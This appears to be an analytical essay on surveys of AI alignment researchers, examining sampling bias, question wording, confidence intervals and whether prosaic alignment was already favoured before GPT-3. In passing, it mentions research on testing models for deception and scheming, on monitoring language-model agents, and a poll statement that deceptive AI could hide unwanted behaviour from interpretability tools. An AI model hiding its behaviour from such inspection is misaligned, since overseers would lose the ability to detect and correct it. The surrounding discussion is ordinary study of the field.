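Readers of Bensinger's survey disagreed about how large a drastic loss has to be. Bensinger would have counted losing 10% of what humanity could achieve. A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk" only where most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. After rereading Bostrom, Bensinger concluded that Bostrom's meaning was close to Ord's and that his own was unusual. He had left the threshold vague because he thought most AI disasters would destroy nearly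 all of the future's value, in which case the exact cut-off would not matter. A respondent who expected milder failures could have given quite different answers depending on whether the threshold was 10% or 90%.

A few respondents gave alternative answers that showed how much the interpretation of a question could matter. One FHI researcher answered 50% to the misalignment question, but would have said about 15% on what they considered the most plausible narrow reading. The broad reading also counted futures that fall short because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. Another respondent answered 56%, assuming that Bensinger meant systems doing things that are bad for the future overall. They would have answered 38% on a literal reading, because the people deploying an AI system may have bad intentions, and the world might then be better off if the system failed to carry them out.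 The average used the higher figure in both cases.

The list of options in the August survey, which Bensinger thought made low answers seem normal, may instead have lowered the estimates. He gave little weight to the low numbers coming first. Comparing the two surveys cannot isolate the list's effect, because they differed in so many other ways. That would require randomly assigning respondents either to choose from the list or to type a number.

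A similar reversal appeared in a later survey of machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported a median estimate of 10% for the risk from humans failing to control AI and 5% for the risk of human extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts thought the reversal might have happened only because different people received the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. When many answers fall on a few round numbers, small differences between groups can move the median a long way. This may also have widened the gap between August and May, though going from 10% to 30% takes more than one step between round numbers.

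#### Bensinger's own views

Respondents knew that Bensinger was running the survey. He had just argued in public that low estimates were a mistake, and he worked at the organisation best known for pessimism. He warned that people who had followed the discussion might have anchored on it or wanted to give answers he would approve of. The August organiser thought this was probably part of the explanation. Aird agreed that it could have had some effect but would not have predicted one so large.

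The published answers can't show whether the exchange with Carlsmith influenced respondents, because Bensinger did not ask whether they had read it. The answers varied widely, which is weak evidence against a strong effect. Several people told Bensinger, a MIRI employee, that the risk was 2%, 3% or 5%. The OpenAI researcher who answered 2% also gave about a 94% chance that humans would build AGI, so the low figure did not come from doubting that AGI would be built.

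#### Reluctance to give high numbers

Bensinger had long suspected that researchers with high estimates kept them to themselves. He wrote that someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth preparing for sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. He thought similar pressures had led scientists and institutions to understate the risk of COVID-19 in early 2020. Researchers might also fear starting a panic that leads to a race between developers or to bad regulation, or being accused of starting one. If the first few people to publish estimates happened to be optimists, their example might have encouraged other optimists to publish and discouraged everyone else.

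One commenter who had taken the August survey said they had felt uneasy about giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, because they did not want to make themselves or the community look weird. They gave their real estimate anyway, and believed the survey was anonymous.

Aird pointed out a problem with this explanation. If people hide high estimates only in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than published estimates do. Three earlier anonymous surveys had asked somewhat similar questions, at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in Grace's study of machine-learning researchers, and in August 2020, and all produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's. Reluctance to speak in public might explain why the May results were higher than the signed estimates in Aird's database, but not why they were higher than those of the anonymous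 August survey. For that, people would have to have been less open with the August organisers than with Bensinger, perhaps because they expected him to welcome a high number. This would be hard to distinguish from the worry that his own views had influenced the answers.

Aird's best guess was that random noise, a tendency for optimists to publish, and the influence of Bensinger's name each had a small effect. The August organiser also favoured a combination, but with the difference in wording instead of the tendency for optimists to publish. Neither had broken the May answers down by type of work. People who worked on governance gave lower estimates than the technical researchers, which suggests a further cause. Sending everyone on both lists the same questionnaire under a neutral name would have helped to separate these causes, but when a reader asked Bensinger whether he or MIRI planned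 more such surveys, he said that his was a one-off.

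## Claims about the majority view, and the later surveys that rated directions

Neither Bensinger nor the organisers of the August 2020 survey asked whether prosaic alignment could succeed. In November 2021, researchers argued in public about how many of their colleagues thought it could, but no survey had measured this. In later surveys, specialists rated research directions, but by then the field and the list of directions had changed.

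### The dispute of November 2021

In a discussion published online that month, Yudkowsky was pessimistic about almost all work on making AGI safe. According to one reader's summary, he thought that a safe method would be useless if it took more than two years longer than an unsafe one, and that prosaic methods would take longer than that. He thought Olah's work might lead to something important, but expected it to achieve "far too little far too late".

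Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied angrily. He wrote that only Yudkowsky and a group of core MIRI people believed prosaic alignment was impossible, and that every other researcher he knew, including Evan Hubinger of MIRI, thought it possible, even if very hard. He thought the opinions of those who worked with neural networks every day should carry more weight. He also complained, much as Christiano had in 2016, that nobody had given a good argument for impossibility. He thought MIRI's opinion had extra credibility because its people had founded the field.

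Several replies questioned what Shimi counted as disagreement with Yudkowsky. One commenter had read Yudkowsky as saying that people would almost certainly fail at alignment because "humans are bad at things", not that it was impossible. Another distinguished "impossible" from "doomed", since a problem can have a solution that nobody finds before someone builds AGI. If Yudkowsky meant "doomed", Shimi's colleagues, who thought alignment was possible but perhaps very hard, did not necessarily disagree with him.

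A further reply separated two questions, how hard the alignment problem is and how powerful prosaic techniques are. The commenter compared Yudkowsky to someone who worries about ageing and keeps meeting people who say they agree with him and then propose cures for cancer. Shimi thought the main disagreement was about the techniques. In defence of prosaic work, he said Christiano and Hubinger were working on the core problems while basing much of their thinking on current machine learning, and he wondered whether people disagreed about how much work counted as "prosaic". The commenter also approved of Christiano, but answered that everyone agreed he was trying to solve foundational problems, so Yudkowsky's complaint was about something else.

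The same commenter said one could also call the debate over whether alignment is a problem at all "one sided", because 95% of machine-learning researchers either saw no problem or expected an easy solution. Someone then cited the 2016 survey of AI researchers, in which 39% called Stuart Russell's version of the problem important and 33% thought it harder than most other problems in the field. The 95% figure was rhetorical, but only a survey could show that it was far off.

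Shimi's claim about alignment researchers had no such check. It was based on the people he knew, and he did not say how many there were or what share of the field they made up. He later apologised for the tone and framing of his comments, and asked readers to put "I feel like" in front of his judgments. His claim may still have been right. It is good evidence that a researcher with many contacts met few people who called prosaic alignment impossible, but much weaker evidence of how many researchers expected it to work in time.

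Two participants suggested better tests. One suggested asking people how high the risk would be if nobody did any more research aimed at aligning AGI. Carlier and colleagues had asked a similar question in 2020, but about losing the support of particular movements for both governance and alignment. The other participant suggested taking actual experiments and betting on how informative people from different schools of thought would find them. He predicted that a typical MIRI researcher would find almost all experimental results less informative than he did, and a few as informative or more so.

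### AE Studio's survey of 2024

AE Studio, a for-profit company that also works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. It recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, and offered to give $40 to charity for every respondent who had a grant for alignment research. The donations came to $3,720, for 93 such respondents. Anyone who saw the post could respond, so the survey has no response rate.

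AE Studio's questionnaire included long personality tests. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a reader said they had quit partway because it was long and asked things they had no interest in answering. The reader suspected that people who finished were more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes, that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and that about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed some two dozen employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

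This shows that real researchers answered, but not that they were typical. The list of employers does not include MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind or Open Philanthropy, four of the six organisations Bensinger had surveyed. Some of their staff may have answered without naming an employer, but the survey may well have missed most people who worked on agent foundations.

Respondents rated directions from "very unpromising" to "very promising". AE Studio took the directions from an existing overview of the field, which sorted them into four groups. The most popular group was work on understanding existing models, by testing what they can do and interpreting their inner workings. Attempts to control models, which AE Studio described as prosaic approaches, came second; these aimed, for instance, to eliminate deception, fine-tune models or make their goals robust. Plans to have AI systems solve the alignment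 problem came third, and theoretical work, such as provably safe designs and the study of corrigibility, came last.

AE Studio expected its own preferred projects to fall into the unpopular theory group, so it had no obvious motive to produce this result. It warned against concluding that theorists should switch to interpretability, and suspected that people liked evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. The respondents generally doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches or was on track to solve alignment before AGI, so someone could rate a direction as the most promising one available and still expect it to fail.

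MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, reported in the comments that its summer 2024 applicants and interested mentors had similar preferences, with theory again last. This gives the survey's result some support, but the survey's respondents overlap with the MATS group. Of the 93 people who earned a donation, 26 chose MATS to receive it, and many of them had probably been through the programme.

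### O'Brien and colleagues' ranking of 2025

*Expert Survey*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave a finer ranking. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the team invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 (about 10%) did. Most of the invitees were chosen because they were first author on an important publication in one of the areas.

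The survey covered 105 areas in 20 categories. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated each area in them for importance and tractability, on five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average ratings on the two scales to get a score of up to 25. They dropped 29 areas that fewer than three people had rated on either scale, including everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, and ranked the remaining 76.

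| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge with scale | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring of agents built on language models | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
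| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 47 | Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 9 |
| 53 | Decision theory | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 7 |
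| 63 | Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 | 3.13 | 10.07 | 9 |
| 69 | Training on feedback from AI systems | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| 76 | How optimisation finds its way through a network's errors | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The exact order near the top means little because only three people rated the importance of the first-ranked area. All three gave it a 5, and if one of them had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues asked readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

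They concluded that specialists preferred practical evaluation to theory, and nine of the fifteen areas rated most promising do involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. But the theory ranked lowest is mostly about why neural networks learn as well as they do. Decision theory and embedded agency, the topics closest to agent foundations, ranked in the lower middle. Debate and amplification ranked above them, but recursive reward modelling and training on AI feedback, which are both prosaic methods, ranked below. The ranking therefore supports a preference for testing models over most other work, but doesn't clearly favour either prosaic training methods or agent foundations.

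Even this comparison has a weakness, because different people rated different categories. Respondents who chose the category on theoretical foundations rated embedded agency, and those who chose the one on overseeing advanced systems rated debate. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that respondents might favour their own areas, but could not check this because the survey was anonymous.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that a method that needs ten years to mature can only score badly on a question about what $10 million could achieve in two years. The threshold for severe harm was also far below an existential catastrophe. Someone who thought embedded agency was essential for controlling a superintelligence but irrelevant to a chemical attack that kills 200 people could have rated it either important or unimportant.

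### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Both surveys' results depend on which people and what work count as part of the field, and people still disagreed about this in 2026. In *PSA*, a post from June of that year, two people who worked on AI safety but not, by their own account, on alignment wrote that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed the Alignment Research Center, where people were pursuing a research bet of Christiano's; probably a newly announced group called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered individuals. They said most of the field did indirect work, such as evaluating capabilities, policy, and controlling systems that might be misaligned. They later wrote that their original title had been needlessly provocative and that they were not confident about where to draw the line.

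One commenter put the number of people doing direct alignment research at "probably a few hundred", counting research on supervising models, making them honest, interpreting them and studying how their training generalises. Another asked why speculative interpretability at the Alignment Research Center qualified when work that built on existing interpretability methods did not. A third couldn't see why DeepMind's research on debate counted if other prosaic work did not, since debate would not keep working for arbitrarily capable systems either.

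That last commenter also distinguished methods meant to work at any level of capability from methods meant only for the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors. Researchers who accept only the first kind will exclude most of their colleagues when counting alignment researchers. A poll limited to the groups named in the post would consist largely of theorists, while a poll of the few hundred would consist mostly of people who work with existing models. The two polls could produce opposite rankings of theory even if no one changed their mind.

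Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to be compassionate towards all sentient beings, ran into the same difficulty with its polls. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward introduced the first round in June in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026), where they wrote that people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. For the next round, which opened to the public in July, they first put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum then cast 1,444 votes on the same statements and one more.

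CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* gives the results on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). On the statement that, at the margin, work on the risk of AI causing suffering on an enormous scale matters more than work on existential risk, the panel averaged +1.2 and the public averaged −1.2. Howie Lempel, a commenter, pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists mainly studied animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI systems, and at least two others focused on suffering. He doubted anyone would say that nearly half of alignment's core researchers worked on these topics. CaML accepted the point and said it would make the panel's leanings clear at the top of the post.

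The polls did not ask people to rank research agendas. The closest item was the statement that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect a model's internal mechanisms. Among public voters, 84% agreed, while the panel was split, with an average of +0.4. Interpretability had been among the most popular directions in 2024, but the polls cannot show whether enthusiasm had fallen since then, because a person may think a tool can be fooled and still want more research on it. One commenter complained that many of the statements were so vague that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

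The choice of sample can also nearly determine a survey's results. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them memos that promoted one agenda, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking in the field. That guess is no better founded than Shimi's impression, but the objection would hold at almost any percentage.

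### Reading later ratings back to 2020

The fact that specialists put theory last in 2024 doesn't show that they already did so when GPT-3 appeared, because most of them had not yet joined the field. Only about 40% of AE Studio's respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so roughly 60% had joined after spring 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3. People who enter a field when language models dominate it are likely to want to work on language models.

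AE Studio reported that restricting the sample in various ways made no statistically significant difference to its main results, which suggests that newcomers and veterans did not differ greatly in 2024. But a small difference would be hard to detect among 125 people, and the veterans could have changed their minds along with everyone else. The survey also missed people who had left the field, such as anyone who worked on agent foundations in 2020 but gave up on it in 2022 and changed professions.

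The options had also changed. Two of the top five areas on O'Brien and colleagues' list, monitoring agents built on language models and testing for scheming, would have meant little to most researchers in early 2020, when no model was capable enough to need either. Critch's ten areas from November 2020 include neither. Value learning was one of the three main approaches in 2020, but none of AE Studio's four groups is devoted to it, and the nearest item, value alignment, is listed under methods for controlling AI. A ranking compares only the options offered, so theory could fall from second place to last place merely because three newer kinds of work were added to the list.

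Ratings of a direction's promise also depend on how much work can be done on it at the time. Interpretability is more attractive when there are capable models to interpret, and when Cotra argued for practising on large models, she assumed that they had only recently become available. A researcher could have held the same views about AGI in 2020 and 2024 but rated the directions differently because the tools had improved.

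Asking veterans what they used to think would avoid some of these problems, but hindsight makes it easy to remember a divided field as united and wrong. Under the June 2026 post, a commenter recalled an assumption "5 years ago" that AGI required fundamental insights into intelligence, and said theoretical alignment had declined because this turned out to be false. Another replied that many people working on theory had long believed that language models could scale to AGI, and cited something they had written ten years earlier. The documents from the time fit the reply better. In 2019 Shah and Gleave disagreed about how far current techniques would go, and Cottier and Shah treated the question as open. By mid-2021, the date the commenter had in mind, GPT-3 was a year old.

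### How far to trust researchers' impressions

For 2020, then, it is hard to find a substitute for researchers' own descriptions of their colleagues' views. AE Studio tested how accurate such descriptions are by asking respondents for their own views and then having them predict the alignment community's. Their predictions about research directions were accurate: they expected evaluations and interpretability to rank highest and theory lowest, as they did.

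Respondents were much worse at predicting their colleagues' views on other subjects. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They thought their colleagues saw advancing AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment research, but most did not. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI, and overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence compared with qualities such as a strong work ethic.

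One plausible reason for the difference is that researchers can see how popular a direction is from papers, grants and job advertisements, but can't see their colleagues' private estimates of when AGI will arrive. They may also be more likely to remember colleagues who speak up about short timelines.

The accuracy on directions is less impressive than it looks, however. If every respondent had assumed that the community shared their own ratings, the average prediction would have matched the average rating exactly, even if nobody knew their colleagues' views. The errors on timelines show that respondents did not always do this, but they may have done it for directions. The average of 125 guesses is also usually better than one person's guess. Finally, AE Studio compared the guesses with the answers of people who chose to take its survey, and they may differ from the field.

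So an impression from 2020 about which kinds of work were fashionable deserves moderate trust, and more if several people from different schools shared it. An impression of what colleagues believed deserves less. Shah's remark about inner alignment falls in between, since published work shows only part of such a disagreement. Shimi's claim was about a belief that some researchers may have had social reasons to keep quiet. He had complained of a taboo on criticising MIRI, and anyone who shared MIRI's pessimism while working at a laboratory would also have had reasons to say little.

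## What these samples can show about prosaic approaches

The 2020 and 2021 surveys can show how prosaic alignment was regarded only if the respondents were representative of alignment researchers in general and their views about risk indicate their views about research. Either assumption can fail even if the other holds.

### From the respondents to the field

When Bensinger tested his 2017 prediction, 11 of 19 researchers (58%) put the risk from too little technical safety research above 10%. If the 19 had been a random draw from a much larger group, the share in that group could still have differed from 58% by chance. The usual measure of this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Statisticians often prefer Wilson's version for small samples. It contains every true share that would make the observed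 result unsurprising. With an observed share *p*, a sample of *n* people and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Of the 19 respondents, 11 gave more than 10%, and the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from about 36% to 77%. Among the 15 who had done technical research, ten gave more than 10%, and the interval runs from about 42% to 85%. Bensinger had predicted a share of at least 80%, a minimum that is just above the first interval and inside the second. Even a random sample of this size would have left his claim in some doubt.

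The real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, because the formula accounts only for random sampling error and these 19 people were not a random sample. Representatives decided whom to send the survey to, recipients decided whether to answer, and 17 of those who answered left out their affiliation and so could not be counted among the 19. If any of these steps favoured people with particular views, a bigger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias. The formula also does not account for the choice of threshold. Changing "more than 10%" to "at least 10%" raises the share from 58% to 84%, a difference of more than half the width of the interval.

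The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. That is doubtful if the aim is to describe researchers beyond these organisations, because colleagues discuss risk and people tend to join groups whose outlook they share. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the average number of people from each group and *r* is the correlation between colleagues' answers. The 19 came from four organisations, so *m* is 4.75. If *r* were 0.25, a value chosen only for illustration, the 19 answers would carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 30–82%. However, the field was small enough that 19 people were a sizeable part of it, which would narrow the interval.

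A cruder method requires no assumptions about the people who did not respond. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field, which is about 52 people if all 75 respondents answered the question. Another 60 people were invited but did not respond. If none of them had lowered their estimate, the share among all 135 would be 52/135, or 39%. If all of them had, it would be 112/135, or 83%. These bounds are 44 percentage points apart because 44% of the people invited did not respond.

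The extremes are unlikely. For most of the 135 people on the list (at least 68) to have lowered their estimate, at least 16 of the 60 non-respondents (27%) would need to have done so. Since 69% of respondents had, the finding that most people lowered their estimate would be wrong only if the two groups differed greatly. It probably holds for the people on the list, although it gives little evidence about why they changed their minds.

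The same method is much less informative for May 2021 because the response rate was lower. On the misalignment question, 34 of the 43 people who gave single numbers answered above 10%, so the share among all roughly 117 recipients could be anywhere from 29% to 92%.

Worst-case reasoning about missing respondents gives a firm answer only when few people are missing. In the *FAQ* on its 2023 expert survey, AI Impacts applied it to people who quit partway. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page, and AI Impacts found that the medians for its two extinction questions would still be 5% if the people who quit were exactly those least concerned about extinction. But that calculation leaves out people who ignored the invitation, who are the main worry in both surveys of alignment researchers.

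A little evidence suggests that a shortage of time before the deadline did not matter much for the response rate. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports a response rate of about 30% among people who received the survey at the start of May 2021 and 28% among those who received it around mid-May, counting only respondents who named an affiliation. The August questionnaire was longer, and length may have mattered more there. A survey specialist at Rethink Priorities, commenting on Clarke's (2021) *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, warned that the people who skip questions or quit are the ones most easily bored or annoyed by them. The remaining answers are therefore not a random subset.

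### Who was on the lists

These calculations take the invitation lists as given, so even if everyone had responded, they would describe only the 135 or 117 people the organisers chose. The August organisers aimed for "prominent" researchers at leading organisations. It takes years to become prominent, so such a list tends to favour approaches that were already established some years earlier. Beth Barnes, who then still worked at OpenAI, suggested most of the former OpenAI staff whom Bensinger contacted. Lists built through acquaintances tend to miss people outside the alignment community, such as an engineer who worked on learning from human feedback but did not think of it as research on long-term risk. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by inviting conference authors, but they reached few alignment specialists.

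The apparent make-up of the field can depend heavily on where one looks. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv. They used software to sort the articles into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, then named the clusters. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Forum and applied work mostly as preprints. A survey of Forum writers would therefore find more theorists than a survey of people who had posted preprints.

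| Cluster | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 |
| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and respecting them | 670 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 |

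Foundations is the largest cluster, but tool and agent alignment, which both study recognisable machine-learning systems, are larger together (1,160 articles). Counting articles also gives more weight to prolific writers. The five most prolific writers in the foundations cluster are credited with 444 articles, up to 45% of the cluster, depending on how many they wrote together. In tool alignment, the top five are credited with 75, at most 13%. A survey that counted each person once would therefore show a smaller share for foundations than a count of articles does.

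Kirchner and colleagues also found that their collection of preprints thinned out after 2019, partly because it extended a list someone else compiled in 2020. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on the preprint server's AI section, which added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they started with. The program was only moderately accurate, and some of those papers probably had little to do with alignment. Including or excluding them could determine whether applied work looks like a minority interest or most of the field.

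The August survey left out the industry laboratories, which is its most important omission for judging support for prosaic alignment. When Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 that researchers practise aligning large models, a commenter from OpenAI wrote that they were already doing something similar there, largely because of Christiano's influence. If researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind favoured prosaic work more than others did, the August sample would underestimate support for it. Suppose that 40% of the 135 people on the list and 80% of safety researchers at the two laboratories preferred prosaic work. The true share would be 47% if there were 30 laboratory researchers and 56% if there were 90. These percentages are invented, but they show that the omission could make a majority look like a minority. Bensinger did not publish how many people at each laboratory received his survey, so his figures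 do not show whether 30 or 90 is closer to the real number.

The May sample did include OpenAI staff, who rated the risk from misalignment lowest. MIRI's researchers, who doubted prosaic alignment most, rated it highest. Concern about misaligned AI is therefore a poor proxy for interest in prosaic methods, and in this small sample the two may even have been inversely related.

### From risk scenarios to research agendas

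Since the August survey asked only about risks, anyone who wants to learn about research agendas from it has to supply an argument.

The argument starts from the two scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which both fit systems built by machine learning. Assuming the same people rated every scenario, these two had a combined mean of 30–36%, against 15–18% for "Superintelligence". Most respondents had also become less inclined to expect a sudden takeover by a single system. On this view, a typical researcher expected the danger to come from ordinary machine-learning systems spread through the economy, and would presumably want research on making such systems safe.

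Christiano's two scenarios each had a median of at least 10%, so at least half of those who rated each one thought machine learning might produce a dangerous system. A researcher who was sure it never could would have put both near zero. But expecting machine-learning systems to be dangerous is only one of the beliefs that would lead someone to work on prosaic alignment, and the survey did not cover the others.

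#### Expecting prosaic AI while preferring theory

In the months after GPT-3 appeared, a reader complained on LessWrong that much safety work seemed designed for a hypothetical kind of AI instead of the prosaic kind people were building. Another reader gave four reasons why a researcher might continue non-prosaic work anyway, only one of which was doubt that AGI would be prosaic. The researcher might also think prosaic safety so hopeless that it made sense to prepare for AGI taking a long time, even if they expected it soon. They might lose too much productivity by changing fields, or find no clear opportunities to contribute to prosaic safety.

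Suppose a theorist would be 60% as productive in prosaic work, the figure the commenter used as an example. Suppose also that prosaic work is useful only if AGI is prosaic, theory is useful only if it is not, and each is equally valuable in the case it suits. If *p* is the probability that AGI will be prosaic, the theorist should switch when 0.6*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 62.5%. A theorist who thought prosaic AGI was 60% likely would be right to stay in theory, although their survey answer would show that they expected prosaic AGI.

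MIRI's 2016 agenda for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, by Taylor and colleagues, assumed that people would need deep new insights into intelligence to align an AGI, even one descended from machine learning. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless took it for a bet on prosaic alignment. A reply from MIRI separated three claims: that aligning prosaic AGI is feasible, that AGI may come from descendants of current techniques, and that studying machine learning can help people understand alignment. The agenda assumed some combination of the last two but not the first. MIRI's researchers later spent little time on it, mostly because they did not find its problems tractable enough, so even someone who accepted its premises might not have chosen to work on it.

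#### Prosaic AI in the "Superintelligence" scenario

The questionnaire's description of "Superintelligence" does not rule out a very large neural network trained by known methods. A respondent could have expected such a network, put 60% on "Superintelligence", and worked full time on training models with human feedback. The 69% who lowered their estimates for "Superintelligence" therefore did not necessarily move towards prosaic AI.

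Confidence in prosaic methods could also lead respondents to give Christiano's scenarios a low share, because they trusted the research aimed at preventing them. Someone who expected prosaic alignment to succeed would think that a catastrophe, if it came, would more likely be a war or deliberate misuse. Someone who thought the research was hopeless might give the scenarios a high share.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much these complications weaken the argument. Suppose that 70% of researchers who preferred prosaic work gave Christiano's scenarios more weight than "Superintelligence", and that 50% of researchers who preferred theory did the same. Learning that a respondent had done so would then raise the chance that they preferred prosaic work from 50% to 58%. The scenario data are probably about this weak as evidence of which agendas researchers preferred.

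#### The timing of the surveys

The survey ran after GPT-3 was released, so even a direct question about agendas would not have shown what researchers thought before then. The questionnaire does give some evidence about the earlier period, because the organisers chose scenarios that were already prominent, and two of them came from Christiano's 2019 essay. A scenario based on machine learning had therefore become a standard reference before GPT-3, however likely respondents thought it was.

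### The case that prosaic approaches were already accepted

Some of the best evidence that opinion had moved before GPT-3 comes from researchers' accounts of how their own views changed. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, Shah recalled that when he joined the field in late 2017, he thought the task was to write down a utility function, a complete numerical description of what an AI system should value. He also expected that ordinary deep learning would not lead to AGI, because it generalised poorly to new situations. He was shaken in June 2018 by OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Both its success and the simplicity of its methods surprised him. He spent months thinking it through and was close to his later views by about the middle of 2019, a year before GPT-3. His interview with AI Impacts that August fits this account.

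In the same discussion, Christiano said that by 2017 he had expected training on human feedback to work fairly well with language models. He said this had shaped his choice of projects and his discussions at OpenAI, but acknowledged that his public writing had not made it clear. He had also gone back to forecasts he wrote down and shared in autumn 2018. In them he gave a 7.5% chance that AI trained on short tasks, with human feedback or similar signals, would transform the world by 2028. He gave another 7.5% chance that such models would be good enough by then but would take a further five to ten years to put to full use. He thought this was higher than almost anyone in machine learning would have given. But he described his general concerns about alignment as broadly similar to those of other alignment researchers.

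Some people also publicly treated the approach as established. When Cotra published *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* in March 2021, a commenter asked why her employer was unsure about funding this kind of research, saying that people already saw it as a standard way to make progress on alignment. The commenter cited OpenAI's summarisation project and earlier work by Christiano, Jan Leike and others on training systems from human judgments. The commenter probably wouldn't have called the approach standard if most of the field had taken it up only in the previous nine months.

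On this account, researchers already had ideas such as debate and amplification, but until GPT-3 they lacked a model capable enough to make practical work on them worthwhile.

### The case that GPT-3 promoted a minority view

Cotra disagreed with the commenter, replying that the work might be a standard way to make progress but had not been the default, since the three older kinds of research had taken up more time and money. Few people knew more than she did about where the money went. She thought nobody had published work that met a stricter definition, which required a model to be capable of doing better than the people judging it could recognise.

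Other people had similar impressions. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that deep learning's progress had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted a particular theory about scale, but that only a few people had accepted this "extreme fringe" theory. A poster wrote in *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* that most approaches to alignment, such as MIRI's, were not relevant to prosaic AGI, and that MIRI considered the relevant proposals almost certainly impossible. The post is one person's understanding and deserves little weight, but it suggests what impression a newcomer could get from the online discussion.

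Matthew Barnett, who joined that discussion in 2019, remembered it similarly in 2023. He thought the reasons for Christiano's greater optimism had spread much less widely on LessWrong than arguments on the other side, such as the difficulty of specifying everything a person wants. Shah's memory partly supports Barnett's. Shah recalled thinking in 2018 that LessWrong was far too attached to the idea of constructing a utility function, and he wrote a series of posts on value learning largely in response.

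On this reading, prosaic alignment before 2020 was the project of a small group around Christiano, which other researchers respected but mostly did not join. GPT-3 persuaded the rest that the systems prosaic alignment was concerned with were real. The August survey came soon enough after GPT-3 that views were still changing, and people who had recently shifted would have answered much like people who had held the same view for years.

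This reading depends heavily on Cotra's categories, which do not separate prosaic from foundational work. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, her main examples of conceptual research are the work of MIRI and Christiano, who disagreed about whether prosaic alignment was possible. Her second category, experiments in small simulated worlds and games, includes research on learning goals from flawed reward signals. Her third is interpretability and robustness research on fairly large neural networks. Much of this work would count as prosaic under Christiano's definition. Her estimate shows that few people were training the largest models on human judgments, but not that most of the field was preparing for some other kind of AI.

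### What researchers' memories are worth

Barnett's main complaint in 2023 was that researchers had rewritten their history. His example was a blog post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about a household robot, trained by reinforcement learning, that might break things while cleaning because nobody had told it not to. Barnett considered the post typical of work before 2020. He argued that if someone now built a robot that cleaned well, respected ordinary moral norms and let people switch it off, researchers should say they had solved much of what they used to call the problem. He expected many to reply that this had never been the hard part.

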